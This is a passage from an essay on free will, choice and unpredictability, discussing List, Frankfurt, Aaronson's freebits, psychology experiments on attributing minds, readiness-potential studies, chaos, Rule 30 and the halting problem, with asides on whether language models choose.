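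List makes three replies in the post. First, scientists are entitled to treat as real whatever their best theories describe, including openness, whether the theories are about particles or people. Second, the objection doesn't contradict his claim. Openness at the macro-level means that one macro-state doesn't settle which macro-states follow, and everyone already grants that the micro-state does settle it. Third, there may be no bottom level. In 2015, he and Marcus Pivato described a possible world with infinitely many levels that alternate between deterministic and indeterministic, in which it would make no sense to ask whether the world is "really" deterministic.

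The second reply is correct about the definition, but it doesn't settle whether openness in that sense gives anyone a real alternative. Jesús Zamora, a reader commenting on The Brains Blog, objected that two exact copies of a deterministic system would always do the same thing next. He compared this to knowing the temperature, pressure and wind speed for every square metre of the Earth's surface and still being unable to tell whether it will rain in a particular place tomorrow. We would conclude that our description was incomplete, not that the atmosphere has several real futures.

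*Compatibilist Libertarianism* takes the objection further, using an example called the atomic slit case to argue that physical facts do bear on what is possible for an agent. Gebharter (2019), in *Free will as a higher-level phenomenon*, takes up List's challenge to show that physical determinism makes it impossible for an agent to do otherwise, using a probabilistic model meant to derive this from List's own assumptions. Knowles, in *Free Will and Modal Responsibility*, is closer to List. He thinks that what counts as possible depends on context and that this can save free will from determinism, but he calls List's version questionable.

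List notes that nearly 60% of professional philosophers in a recent survey described themselves as compatibilists, though they don't necessarily accept his way of reconciling free will with determinism. The lamp example doesn't resolve the dispute, which seems to be about whether "he could have ordered wine" is a claim about a man who prefers juice or about a particular arrangement of atoms.

### Whether a chooser needs alternatives at all

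Whether a choice is predictable would matter less if free will didn't require alternatives. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that it doesn't, using the example of Martin Luther, the sixteenth-century church reformer. When asked to reaffirm or withdraw his criticism of the Roman Catholic Church, Luther reaffirmed it and allegedly said, "Here I stand; I can do no other." Dennett points out that we regard this as a free choice. Luther was taking full responsibility for what he did rather than making an excuse, and the act was his own because it came from his convictions.

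List accepts that Luther acted freely but doesn't take his words literally. Luther was physically able to withdraw the criticism, but that would have meant betraying his values, which he wasn't willing to do. Anyone who knew him well could have predicted that he would refuse, just as List's friends can predict his drink.

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1969 that a person can be morally responsible for an action even without an alternative. In his best-known example, Black wants Jones to do a certain thing, and will make him do it only if Jones is about to decide against it. Jones decides to do it for his own reasons, so Black does nothing. Jones couldn't have avoided doing it, but he seems just as responsible as he would have been without Black.

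The example's weak point is that Black has to know what Jones will decide before Jones decides it. If an earlier sign, such as a blush, is infallible, then something had already settled Jones's decision, and people who think determinism rules out free will won't agree that he was free. If the sign is fallible, Jones may still decide the other way before Black can stop him, so he has an alternative. Compatibilists can ignore this problem because they think a decision can be free even if it was already settled.

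It is hard to deny that Jones made a choice, whatever the example shows about responsibility. He considered two options and took one for a reason, without knowing that the other was unavailable. This suggests that an agent can choose between options it believes are open, even if only one is. A program could do that too if it represented several moves and settled on one because of a goal, even though its code allowed only one result. Whether any program really has goals and representations is a separate question.

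### Aaronson's limit on predictability

In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, Aaronson (2013) accepts that free will isn't the same as unpredictability, but he thinks a being must be unpredictable, in a strong sense, to have free will. If an outsider could predict everything a system does, in practice and not just in principle, he asks, "Why not admit that we now fully understand what makes this system tick?"

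Aaronson does not object to List's diner example. He points out that if people weren't partly predictable, advertisers would have nothing to exploit and nobody would have a stable character. He imagines a machine that correctly predicts which dinners, films and socks people will choose but regularly fails on life-changing decisions. He suspects most people would find this a little unsettling but would still think of themselves as free. He worries about a machine that never fails and whose predictions the person can check afterwards.

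Aaronson imagines a robot that takes its random numbers from decaying atoms. Nobody can say what the robot will do next, but he would still count it as predictable, because an outsider could calculate the exact probabilities. If we replaced the atoms with a pseudorandom program and changed nothing else, he argues, it would be absurd to say that the robot had just lost its free will. True chance therefore doesn't make the robot any freer. He thinks freedom requires Knightian uncertainty, which even the best possible observer couldn't reduce to exact probabilities. He calls this kind of freedom "Knightian freedom" to distinguish it from free will, which also requires that the choice be one's own. He thinks that further requirement lies outside science.

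Part of Aaronson's reason is that he sees no way to tell a perfect predictor of a person from a second copy of her. If engineers could build such a copy, she could travel to Mars by sending a description of her brain and having a machine there build a new body. Someone would then have to decide what to do with the original on Earth. Aaronson admits that these puzzles only give us a reason to care whether people can be copied, and aren't evidence that they can't be.

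The point about copies also weakens Aaronson's argument. If the only way to predict a woman's decisions perfectly is to build a copy of her and see what it decides, the predictor doesn't need to understand how she decides. And if the copy reaches the same decision by weighing the same reasons, the prediction depends on a choice, which is what predictability was supposed to rule out. Aaronson could answer that she would still feel less free if a sealed envelope turned out to contain every decision she had made that year. She probably would, but the feeling might be mistaken.

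### Where Knightian freedom could come from

Whether people have Knightian freedom depends on physics. Aaronson is looking for a limit on prediction that no future technology could overcome, and he thinks only quantum mechanics could provide one. Under the no-cloning theorem, no procedure can perfectly copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state. Measuring the state doesn't help, because this reveals only a little of its information and destroys the rest.

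His proposal, which he says he remains sceptical of himself, runs roughly as follows:

1. Nobody has reliable probabilities for the exact quantum state in which the universe began.
2. Some tiny pieces of that state, which he calls freebits, have survived until now without leaving any earlier trace from which a predictor could work out the odds.
3. A freebit reaches a brain and disturbs a few molecules beside a nerve cell, so that the cell fires when it otherwise wouldn't have.
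4. This sets off other cells, and the person decides differently.

Each step could be false. The faint radiation left over from the early universe is one possible carrier of freebits, but it was released about 380,000 years after the Big Bang, and something in that hot early period might already have fixed the odds. It is also unclear whether someone deep in a mine, shielded from the radiation, would lose her freedom until she came back up. The brain would have to magnify the disturbance quickly enough to matter, and without side effects that a predictor could read instead. Aaronson considers it a merit of the proposal that scientists could test it. If brains were as predictable as a computer with a random number generator, he says, the proposal would be wrong.

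Aaronson thinks probabilities probably suffice to describe the weather, so a storm would lack the Knightian freedom that a person might have. Suppose a supercomputer with the best possible measurements gives a 23% chance of a thunderstorm in Shanghai on a certain day next year. One more butterfly could change whether the storm happens, but it would hardly change the 23%, which already averages over countless small disturbances. In a brain, a single cell on the verge of firing might change the odds of what the person does.

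In the objection he takes most seriously, a computer runs a deterministic program that converses as well as a person. When two options are roughly equal, the program breaks the tie with data from motion sensors in a gerbil's box. If the gerbil's movements are subject to Knightian uncertainty, so are the computer's answers. The computer would then seem to gain the capacity for freedom when someone connected the sensors and lose it when someone disconnected them.

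Aaronson replies that the gerbil is part of the computer's surroundings, because we can swap it for another source of noise and still have the same program. In a brain, we might not be able to separate the noise from the thinking. This explains why the gerbil doesn't count, but not why noise we can't remove would make a decision any more the person's own. Aaronson doesn't claim that it would, since he considers his condition necessary for free will but not sufficient.

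A language model doesn't meet it. Its files can be copied to many computers, and for any given text the software computes the exact probability of each next token. A company may keep the files secret, but Aaronson asks what an observer with any physically possible technology could find out. What users will type may be uncertain in the Knightian sense, but that uncertainty, like the gerbil's, comes from outside. If Aaronson is right, no language model on an ordinary computer has free will, however well it reasons. It might still choose, since choice doesn't require free will.

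### Building unpredictability in

Some writers on artificial free will have also linked it to unpredictability. List gives Krausová and Hazan's *Creating Free Will in Artificial Intelligence* (2013) as an example, and cites Hadley's *The Free Will Algorithm* (2025) among the discussions of whether a system could have free will without being sufficiently unpredictable. According to Sanchis's *A Model of Free Will for Artificial Entities* (2018), Krausová and Hazan concluded that free will was worth studying in research on general artificial intelligence.

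Sanchis's own proposal is specific enough to program. He says an agent has free will if it can make a predictable choice and then immediately make another one at random. In his example, an agent has to travel up to ten kilometres. It drives if it is raining, cycles if the sky is grey and walks if the weather is nice. The sun is shining, so it decides to walk. If something, perhaps a change of mood, then trips an internal switch, the agent picks at random from driving, cycling, walking and staying where it is.

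Sanchis argues that the design needs both halves. Without the random half, the agent would be like an accounting program, and without the predictable half it would behave erratically. He also wants to improve on an older model that goes back to the psychologist and philosopher William James. In that model, the agent first produces possibilities, partly by chance, and then selects one without any chance. Sanchis objects that an ordinary chess program fits this older model, though it doesn't fit his own.

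But a programmer could easily make it fit by adding a switch that occasionally threw out the best move and played a random legal one instead. The program would then satisfy Sanchis's definition, though it would lose more games, and it is hard to see why it would have more free will than before. In James's model, the agent's reasons at least determine the final choice, whereas in Sanchis's a random draw does. Sanchis's agent that sets off by car on a sunny day therefore hasn't chosen the car, any more than the two friends chose the Thai restaurant when their coin came up tails.

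Sanchis also requires much less unpredictability than Aaronson. He says the quality of the random draw is secondary, so an ordinary pseudorandom program would do, and anyone who knew its seed and when the switch would trip could predict the result. Aaronson wouldn't regard such a program as free in any sense. But Sanchis presents his model as engineering, useful for creating artificial characters, and accepts that "free will" has other meanings.

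The table below sorts four cases by whether they are predictable and whether they choose. Two of its cells are in dispute. Sanchis would say that a diner who never departs from his habit isn't exercising free will. Aaronson would doubt that the diner had free will if a machine could also predict everything else he did. Both could still accept that he chooses his drink. The thermostat's place is also disputed because some philosophers are willing to describe it as a very simple agent that "wants" the room at 20°C. A language model could go in either the predictable or the unpredictable column, depending on whether the person predicting it has the files and the seed, and whether it chooses is the open question.

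| | Predictable | Hard to predict |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses | A diner who never orders alcohol (disputed: is the choice free?) | A stranger on a train deciding what to say |
| Does not choose | A thermostat (disputed: is it a very simple agent?) | A tossed coin |

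## Experiments on people who judge and people who decide

Psychologists have tested whether people treat random behaviour as freely chosen. To some extent they do, even when the behaviour is their own.

### Key presses and triangles

Ebert and Wegner (2011), in *Mistaking Randomness for Free Will*, asked 249 people from Harvard's pool of volunteers to press keys on a computer. The letter P or Q appeared on the screen, the participant pressed the matching key, and two seconds later another letter appeared, 100 times in all. The letters alternated for some participants and were chosen at random by the computer for the others. Afterwards, participants rated their agreement from 1 to 5 with four statements, for example that they had freely chosen which keys to press, or that they'd had no choice. With the scores for the negative statements reversed, their average rating for how free they felt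 was 3.41 with alternating letters and 3.81 with random ones.

The screen told everyone what to press, so neither group had more choice than the other. The random version was a little harder, so half the participants in each group saw a preview ("I'll press P") just before each letter. The preview removed the differences in speed and accuracy, but the difference in felt freedom remained, and it didn't depend on whether participants believed in free will.

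One of the four statements, that the key the participant pressed was the unavoidable product of prior events, makes the result less clear. When letters alternate, each letter does settle the next, so a participant who agreed may just have noticed the pattern. The two statements about choosing freely are better evidence of a mistake. Scores on these were also higher with random letters, but the difference wasn't statistically significant among participants who saw previews or among those who didn't.

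In the second pair of experiments, participants judged coloured triangles that moved around a screen, imagining them as aliens on another planet. Each alien performed seven rounds of nine actions: three moves forward, two left turns, two right turns and two rests. One kind of alien repeated the same routine in every round, while the other did the same nine actions in a newly shuffled order each time, so it moved and turned exactly as often. Neither kind pursued any visible goal. In experiment 2a, with 299 people, the repeating alien scored 2.76 for free choice and the shuffled one 3.36.

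These participants weren't clearly mistaken, because they knew only how the aliens moved, and for all they knew, the shuffled one really was making decisions. Ebert and Wegner therefore ran experiment 2b, in which they told another 103 people that the aliens could travel only on flat ground. The video showed the flat ground as a white path through rougher terrain. The path covered exactly the places the alien would visit, so viewers could see from the start everywhere it would go. The terrain constrained both kinds of alien equally, and participants in both groups understood this about equally well, but they still saw more free choice in the shuffled alien.

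| Experiment | What participants rated | Fixed sequence | Random sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Their own key presses | 3.41 | 3.81 |
| 2a | An alien with no visible path | 2.76 | 3.36 |
| 2b | An alien on a visible path | 2.67 | 3.26 |

Experiment 2b weakens the explanation that people were only guessing at hidden decisions, but doesn't rule it out. A path limits where an alien can go but doesn't determine when it turns or rests, just as a tram driver who can't steer can still decide when to brake. Calling someone wrong about an imaginary alien is also odd. The program that moved the triangles chose nothing, but nobody asked the participants about the program.

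Ebert and Wegner describe the effects as modest. The order of the letters accounted for about 5% of the variation in ratings in the first experiment, and the order of the aliens' actions for 11% to 13% in the other two. Participants rated the shuffled aliens only slightly above the middle of the scale. In experiment 2b, participants who rated the shuffled alien thought it freer but held it no more responsible for any harm it might do (3.03 against 3.00).

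The two psychologists also say that randomness is neither necessary nor sufficient for behaviour to look free. Fully determined behaviour might look free if it is complicated enough. Random behaviour has to make sense in context to look free, as it does when someone picks between two options she likes about equally. A guest who answers "Tuesday" when offered tea or coffee is unpredictable, but her host will probably think she misheard. A language model's random draw usually makes sense in context, because it favours words the network has scored as likely to fit.

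### Gadgets, robots and marbles

*Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) offers a different explanation for why unpredictable things seem to have minds. People want to understand, predict and control what is around them, and they know a lot about minds from having one. Thinking of a puzzling object as a creature with wishes may therefore help them make sense of it. The paper reports six studies that tested this idea.

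In the first, they asked students how often their computers malfunctioned and whether the computers seemed to have minds of their own. The two answers had a correlation of 0.52 among 49 students. In another group of 63, malfunctions had a correlation of 0.34 with the impression that the computer had beliefs and desires. These correlations don't show that the malfunctions caused the impression, since students with unreliable computers might, for example, also know less about how computers work.

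The second study varied predictability directly. Thirty-two people read descriptions of 30 gadgets, including Clocky, an alarm clock that looks like a furry animal. In the predictable version, the owner can program Clocky either to run away or to jump on top of her when she presses snooze. In the unpredictable version, she can't control which it does. Participants then rated each gadget from 1 to 7 on whether it had a mind of its own, intentions, free will, consciousness and emotions. The unpredictable gadgets averaged 2.02 and the predictable ones 1.69. People found the unpredictable gadgets less attractive and less efficient, so they didn't give them higher ratings just because they liked them more. But both averages are close to the bottom of the scale, so most participants evidently didn't think the gadgets had much of a mind.

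They may also have been speaking loosely, as people do when they say that a car doesn't want to start. To check, the researchers put 23 people in a brain scanner while they judged whether the gadgets had minds of their own. The participants rated the unpredictable gadgets 2.73 out of 5 and the predictable ones 1.58. The unpredictable gadgets also produced more activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is active when people think about other people's minds. Waytz and colleagues take this as a sign that the participants meant what they said. They acknowledge that the region is also involved in other things, such as processing rewards and prediction errors, but point out that its activity rose and fell with that of other regions involved in thinking about minds. This is some evidence, but it doesn't prove that the participants were thinking of the gadgets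 as having minds.

The fourth study is the closest to a coin toss. Fifty-five visitors to a science museum in Chicago each used a computer to put ten yes-or-no questions to a robot called Asimo. The answers had nothing to do with the questions. Some visitors got five yeses and five noes in random order, others got eight yeses and two noes, and the rest got two yeses and eight noes. On a scale from 1 to 5, visitors gave the evenly split Asimo 1.87 for having a mind, against 1.57 for the one that mostly said yes and 1.26 for the one that mostly said no. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant. The robot that answered like a fair coin scored highest, but unpredictability may not be the whole reason. A robot that says yes to nearly everything can seem not to be listening, while a mixture of answers looks more like a listener's.

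In the fifth study, sixty-three people watched videos of a robot called R1 doing things like putting away dishes. Each video stopped before the end. Some of the people had to predict what R1 would do next, and earned a dollar for each correct answer. They rated its mind at 2.20 out of 7, while people who only watched rated it at 1.65. The robot behaved the same way for everyone, so the difference must have come from the observers, but the study can't separate the effect of the money from the effect of having to predict.

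Control may matter as well as prediction. In *The role of control in attributing intentional agency to inanimate objects*, Barrett and Johnson (2003) had people describe moving marbles. Those who couldn't control the marbles used more words about intentions than those who could. Waytz and colleagues object that the experimenters only counted these words, so people without control may have used more of them because they said more overall.

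In the last of their own studies, Waytz and colleagues reversed the question and asked whether thinking of something as having a mind makes it seem more predictable. Forty-two people watched videos of a puppy, a robot, Clocky and some moving shapes. The researchers asked them to imagine a humanlike mind for two of these and to describe only the behaviour of the other two. Participants felt that they understood the two they had imagined with minds better and could better predict what those two would do, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. They didn't make any actual predictions, so we don't know whether they were right.

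If this explanation is correct, people ascribe minds to unpredictable things because they hope a mind will make those things more predictable, not because they think minds are unpredictable. In a follow-up survey, 24 out of 39 people said predictable movement was more typical of humans than random movement.

Ebert and Wegner argue that randomness makes it look as if more than one thing could have happened, and that people take this for freedom. Their explanation fits the key presses better, since the participants already knew that they had minds. Waytz and colleagues' explanation fits R1 better, since its behaviour was no more random for one group than for the other. Both could be true, especially as the two teams didn't measure quite the same thing. *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) describes a survey in which Gray and colleagues found that people's judgements about minds depend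 on two questions: whether something can make plans and carry them out, and whether it has sensations and feelings. Waytz and colleagues combined intentions and emotions in one score, so it's hard to tell whether people thought that Clocky was deciding something or feeling something.

### Whether the attributions are mistaken

These experiments only compare how people rate more and less predictable things. The ratings differed, but the difference doesn't show which rating is closer to the truth, so we can't conclude from it that people who think a chatbot chooses its words are making the same mistake as the museum visitors.

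Waytz and colleagues describe an earlier study in which people rated two dogs on traits such as having a conscious will. The less predictable dog got higher ratings. Presumably both dogs wanted things, and if either rating was wrong, it may have been the one for the more predictable dog. People might also give too little credit to a person of regular habits, or to a machine that pursued a goal dependably, because it never surprised them.

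Explaining why someone believes something also doesn't show that the belief is false. If a nervous man takes every creak in the night for a burglar, his nerves explain the belief, but it is still true on the night when there is a burglar. His belief isn't a good reason for anyone else to call the police, though, since he'd be convinced anyway. Similarly, random answers can give people some of the impression that a chatbot is choosing, so that impression is only weak evidence that it chooses. Whether it does remains an open question.

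The experiments with triangles and gadgets also leave out much of what makes chatbots seem human. Waytz and colleagues give two other reasons why people see minds in things, because the things resemble humans and because people want company. A chatbot writes fluent sentences and is available at any hour, so it might seem to have a mind even if it gave every user the same answers.

In *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?*, Astobiza (2023) asked the public about both, and Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues (2024) collected 3,500 responses from Americans about sentient AI in one survey in 2021 and two in 2023. Surveys can measure how common such beliefs are, but finding out whether unpredictability causes them requires an experiment that varies it. This would be fairly easy with a chatbot. One group could talk to a model at temperature zero and another to the same model with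 random sampling, and both could ask some of their questions twice. If the second group saw more free choice in the model, and the answers were equally good, the random sampling would be the likely reason.

### Reasoned and arbitrary decisions

Other experiments study people as they make decisions. Many concern the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that scalp electrodes can detect before a movement. In 1983, Benjamin Libet and colleagues reported that it began before the moment when people said they had consciously decided to move. Some scientists concluded that the brain makes such decisions unconsciously and that the feeling of deciding is an illusion.

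But the participants in these experiments moved a hand for no reason, at a moment they chose. In *Neural precursors of decisions that matter*, Maoz, Yaffe and colleagues (2019) tested whether the same signal comes before decisions that people make for reasons. Their participants first rated how much they would like to support each of 50 non-profit organisations. They then saw the organisations in pairs, such as one for and one against gun control, and pressed a key with the left or right hand. In some rounds, they chose which organisation should get $1,000. In others, both would get $500 whichever key they pressed, so the choice of key was arbitrary. The donations were real, but the researchers paid only those selected by lottery. If every entry had an equal chance, any single choice had about a 1 in 7,200 chance of deciding where the $1,000 went.

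The researchers analysed recordings from 18 people and found a clear readiness potential before the arbitrary presses but not before the deliberate ones. Individually, 14 of the 18 showed a reliable slope in the signal before arbitrary decisions, and 5 did before deliberate decisions. Deliberate decisions took more than twice as long, so the researchers also compared the quickest of them with the slowest arbitrary ones, and got the same result. The evidence that the signal was completely absent before deliberate decisions was weaker. One statistical test was inconclusive until the researchers changed the stretch of recording used as a baseline, and they allow that the signal may only have been much smaller.

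Their explanation builds on a model that Aaron Schurger and colleagues published in 2012. Brain activity drifts up and down at random, and when someone has no reason to move at one moment instead of another, she moves when the activity crosses a threshold. Researchers line up many recordings at the moment of movement and average them. Since every recording ends at the threshold, the average climbs towards it. Similarly, if we averaged a river's water levels over the week before each of its floods, the average would rise towards the flood, even if nothing at the start of the week had made a flood certain.

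Maoz and colleagues extended this into a race between two running totals, one for each organisation. The first total to reach the threshold wins. In Schurger's kind of model, a total $x$ changes over a short time $\Delta t$ by

$$\Delta x = (I - kx)\,\Delta t + c\,\xi\sqrt{\Delta t}$$

Here $I$ is a steady push towards that option, $k$ is the rate at which the total leaks away, $c$ is the strength of the noise and $\xi$ is a fresh random number. Without noise, the total would level off at $I/k$.

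The researchers set the threshold at 0.3 and chose the other values to fit people's behaviour. For an easy deliberate choice, the push was 0.23 for the favoured organisation and 0.06 for the other, with a leak of 0.52. Without noise, the favoured total would level off at about 0.44, well above the threshold, and the other at about 0.12, well below it. The less favoured organisation could therefore win only if the noise was unusually favourable to it. For an easy arbitrary choice, the pushes were almost equal, at 0.24 and 0.21, and the noise was nearly three times as strong. Either total could reach the threshold, and noise largely determined which reached it first.

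On this account, an arbitrary press is something like a coin toss inside the head, and a deliberate choice mostly isn't. In the model, the two processes happen in different parts of the brain, and only the part that settles arbitrary presses lies under the electrode that records the readiness potential. Chance and reasons both contribute to each kind of decision, but in very different proportions, and the small amount of noise in the deliberate process doesn't make its decisions coin tosses.

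### Later results on the readiness potential

Six years later, a team that again included Maoz got the opposite result in *A multi-measurement study of the relation between deliberation and volition* (Pech, Caspar and colleagues, 2025). Fifty people chose between two options by squeezing a grip with one hand or the other. Each option added virtual paint to coloured buckets. In some rounds full buckets were worth money, and in the arbitrary rounds they were worth nothing. The readiness potential was stronger before the rewarded decisions than before the arbitrary ones. The evidence wasn't overwhelming, since the main comparisons favoured a difference over no difference by a factor of only about two to four.

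The authors suggest several reasons for the conflict. Their participants had to wait at least a second before responding, while those in the 2019 study pressed a key as soon as they had decided. The grips registered force only every tenth of a second, and the signal had an unusual shape. The participants were also earning money for themselves rather than directing a donation. Two older studies had found a stronger readiness potential when arbitrary actions earned a reward, so the money may have mattered more than the deliberation.

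Pech and colleagues also describe three studies that found no significant difference. In one, some people played a game in which they had to save a whale, while others played a version without a goal. In another, people made moral judgements that they believed either would or would not influence real criminal trials. The third compared a 192-metre bungee jump with a one-metre jump in two participants. Pech and colleagues point out that the statistics in these studies couldn't show that the signals were the same, and that the experiments may have been too small to find a difference.

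So we can't safely say that the readiness potential marks coin-like decisions and is missing from reasoned ones. The race model could still be roughly right about arbitrary presses, but one of the main results in its favour was that the signal was absent before deliberate choices, and the newer experiment didn't reproduce that result. Pech and colleagues still agree with the earlier team that researchers can't simply apply findings about meaningless decisions to meaningful ones.

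They also asked their participants how much their actions had felt like their own. On a scale from 0 to 100, the answers averaged about 70 in the arbitrary rounds and 75 in the rewarded ones, and hard choices felt no more willed than easy ones. In Ebert and Wegner's experiment, people felt freer when their key presses were random, but here they felt slightly more in control when they had a reason. The questions were different, so these results don't contradict each other, but they suggest that randomness isn't the only thing that makes an action feel free.

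The conflict over brain signals doesn't affect the data on what people chose in the donation experiment. Maoz and colleagues compared each choice with that person's earlier ratings of the organisations. Always predicting the higher-rated organisation would have been correct for about 91% of the deliberate choices, and about 99% of those where the ratings were far apart. For the arbitrary presses, the same method would have been correct 52% of the time, hardly better than guessing.

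That is partly because the instructions for the arbitrary rounds told people not to follow their preferences. They had reasons to press a key, such as getting on with the experiment, but no reason to press the left one instead of the right. When they had a reason to prefer one side, their choices became much easier to predict.

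## What mathematics says about the limits of prediction

When people have no reason to prefer one key to another, their choices are hard to predict. People are very complicated, but a simple process can be that hard to predict too. A child with a calculator can produce a series of numbers that no forecaster can predict for long.

### One line of arithmetic

Take a number between 0 and 1, multiply it by one minus itself, and multiply the result by 4. Then do the same to the new number, and so on:

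$$x_{n+1} = 4x_n(1-x_n)$$

Mathematicians call this the logistic map. It is deterministic, since each number fixes the next. From 0.3, for example, it always gives 0.84 and then 0.5376. Suppose a forecaster mismeasures the starting number as 0.301.

| Step | True value | Forecast | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3000 | 0.3010 | 0.0010 |
| 1 | 0.8400 | 0.8416 | 0.0016 |
| 2 | 0.5376 | 0.5332 | 0.0044 |
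| 4 | 0.0225 | 0.0176 | 0.0049 |
| 6 | 0.3208 | 0.2576 | 0.0632 |
| 8 | 0.4476 | 0.7190 | 0.2714 |
| 10 | 0.0434 | 0.6202 | 0.5768 |

The gap doubles at each step on average, though it shrinks at the third and the ninth. After $n$ steps, an initial error is roughly $2^n$ times its original size. With an initial error of one part in ten billion, the forecast is worthless after about 33 steps, because $2^{33} \times 10^{-10} \approx 0.86$, which is most of the range from 0 to 1. An instrument a thousand times as precise would add only about ten steps. A system in which small errors grow this rapidly is called chaotic.

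We can see where the doubling comes from by writing $x$ as $\sin^2(\pi y)$, with $y$ also between 0 and 1. Since $4\sin^2(\pi y)\cos^2(\pi y) = \sin^2(2\pi y)$, each step doubles $y$ and drops any whole number. In binary, doubling moves the digits one place to the left, so 0.01101 becomes 0.1101 and then 0.101. The map is much like the endless row of printed digits moving past a small window. A forecaster who knows the first 33 binary digits of $y$ has none left after 33 steps. The later digits were there from the start but were too small to measure.

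If we change the 4 to a 2, the formula becomes very easy to predict, because it settles at 0.5 from any starting number between 0 and 1. From 0.3, for example, it gives 0.42, 0.4872 and 0.4997. The two formulas are equally long, so we can't judge how predictable a program is from its length. Large systems can be easy to predict too. *Computational irreducibility and compatibilism* (Krumm and Müller, 2021) points out that astronomers can calculate the orbit of a gas planet without considering its molecules.

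Even the chaotic version is statistically predictable, as a coin is. From almost any starting number, about 20% of the values in a long run will be below 0.1 and another 20% above 0.9. Chaos alone therefore wouldn't give anyone the Knightian freedom Aaronson is looking for.

### Rule 30

The logistic map is hard to predict because nobody can measure the starting number exactly. But a system can be hard to predict even when we know its starting state and rule perfectly.

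Rule 30 is a cellular automaton, which is a row of black and white cells that a fixed rule replaces with a new row, over and over. Writing 1 for black and 0 for white, the rule is

$$\text{new cell} = \text{left XOR (centre OR right)}$$

where "centre" is the cell directly above the new one, and "left" and "right" are that cell's neighbours. OR gives 1 if at least one of its two inputs is 1, and XOR gives 1 if exactly one is. In other words, the new cell copies the left one if the centre and right cells are both white, and otherwise takes the opposite colour. Starting from a single black cell, the first five rows are:

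```
....#....
...###...
..##..#..
.##.####.
##..#...#
```

The middle column begins black, black, white, black, black. In *Announcing the Rule 30 Prizes*, the physicist Stephen Wolfram (2019) offered $30,000 in prizes for answers to three questions about this column: whether it ever starts repeating, whether black and white are equally common in the long run, and whether finding the $n$th cell always takes work at least proportional to $n$. The column doesn't repeat in its first billion cells, of which 500,025,038 are black. In September 2026, *Finite Configurations Cannot Generate a Constant Trace in Rule 30* (2026) proved that the column never settles permanently on one colour, but nobody had yet ruled out every other repeating pattern.

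Some automata have shortcuts. In one of Wolfram's examples, the middle column follows the Thue–Morse sequence. To find term 1,000,000, we write the number in binary, 11110100001001000000, and count the 1s. There are seven, which is odd, so the term is 1. A machine that reads the binary digits one at a time needs only two internal states, one for "odd so far" and one for "even so far". According to *Diagonal Periods and Newton Supports of Rules 30, 86 and 135* (2026), a machine that did the same for Rule 30, reading the digits from the right, would need at least 8,191 states.

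Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the only way to find out what it will do is to go through essentially all of its steps. He thinks many simple systems are like this. Nobody has proved that Rule 30 is irreducible, and even if it is, less detailed predictions are still possible. For example, anyone can predict that about half of the next million cells in Rule 30's middle column will be black.

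### Irreducibility and free will

Wolfram thinks irreducibility also explains why people seem free. In *A New Kind of Science*, he suggests that although brain cells presumably follow definite laws, the brain as a whole carries out an irreducible computation, so no law would let anyone work out the result more directly than by carrying out that computation. He says our main criterion for thinking a system is free seems to be that we can't readily predict it. He applies this to a cellular automaton too, and says we might well describe it as just deciding to do this or that.

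This plausibly explains why people and machines *seem* free, and it fits the experiments with triangles and gadgets. The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord, whom Krumm and Müller quote, objected that it doesn't show that anyone *is* free. Wolfram may not have meant it to. According to notes on a talk in Joho the Blog's *[NKS] Jason Cawley* (2003), Cawley, a researcher for the book, said it claimed only that behaviour can be unpredictable without being undetermined, and that people on both sides of the debate confuse being free with being unpredictable.

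But in a note to the book, Wolfram relates the amount of free will in a decision to the amount of computation the decision takes. Someone who returns a lost wallet without hesitating would then have less free will than someone who spends a long time choosing between two brands of toothpaste. A computer also does an enormous amount of computation to work out the billionth row of Rule 30, but it doesn't decide anything. Wolfram could reply that his measure applies only to decisions, but then we'd need some other way to tell which computations are decisions.

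Krumm and Müller try to get closer to actual freedom with the example of a cook called John. One morning he remembers his late Canadian wife and makes an omelette with cranberries and maple syrup. Engineers scanned him and his flat the night before, and a computer locked in a safe has worked out what he would cook. It shouldn't matter to John's freedom whether the computer finished before or after breakfast. Krumm and Müller think the important question is whether the computer could get the right answer without reproducing something that corresponds to his thoughts about his wife. If it couldn't, those thoughts may be the real source of what he cooked.

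They conjecture that most programs are the source of their outputs in this sense, but they haven't proved it. Their question is better than Wolfram's because it doesn't depend on speed. It still doesn't single out choosers, because a property that most programs have will also belong to many that choose nothing. For example, if nobody can work out Rule 30's middle column without reproducing the rows, then the rows are the source of the column.

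### Why no program can tell whether every program stops

Some questions about programs can't be answered by any general method, however long we wait. The best-known example is whether a program will ever stop. Running the program will answer the question if it stops, but a program that is still running after a year might stop the next day or run forever.

The mathematician Alan Turing published the essential argument in 1936. In modern terms, it goes like this:

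1. Suppose somebody has written a perfect tester. We give it the text of any program and an input, and it always prints either "stops" or "runs forever", and is always right.
2. We use the tester to write another program, called Contrary. When we give Contrary the text of a program, it runs the tester to find out what that program would do with its own text as input. If the tester prints "stops", Contrary goes into an endless loop. If the tester prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
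3. We give Contrary its own text. If the tester prints "stops", Contrary runs forever, and if the tester prints "runs forever", Contrary stops.
4. The tester is wrong either way, so there can't be a perfect tester.

This doesn't mean that any particular program is beyond prediction. A different tester could be right about Contrary, although it would be wrong about some other program. A chatbot with a limit on the length of its answers will always stop. Any deterministic computer with a fixed amount of memory and no new input must eventually either stop or return to an earlier state and repeat itself, so waiting long enough would show which it does. But with just 300 bits of memory, it could go through about $2 \times 10^{90}$ states first.

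As Krumm and Müller explain, the physicist Seth Lloyd adapted the proof to decisions. Any general method for predicting what a decision-maker will decide within a given time must sometimes take longer than the decision itself. Lloyd thinks most people regard themselves as free because, in general, they can't know what they will decide without going through a process at least as long as deciding. There are exceptions, since List presumably knows before he sits down that he won't order wine. Lloyd's result also covers any program that answers yes or no, including one that only checks whether a number is prime.

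### Doing the opposite of any forecast

Contrary needs a tester before it can prove the tester wrong. A much simpler program will do the same to anyone who shows it a forecast. In the programming language Python, it takes one line:

```
print(1 - int(input()))
```

A program can be written so that when someone types in 0 or 1 as a forecast of its output, it prints the other number. Ismael (2019), in *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, describes a box that is given a prediction of whether it will flash red or green, and then flashes the other color.

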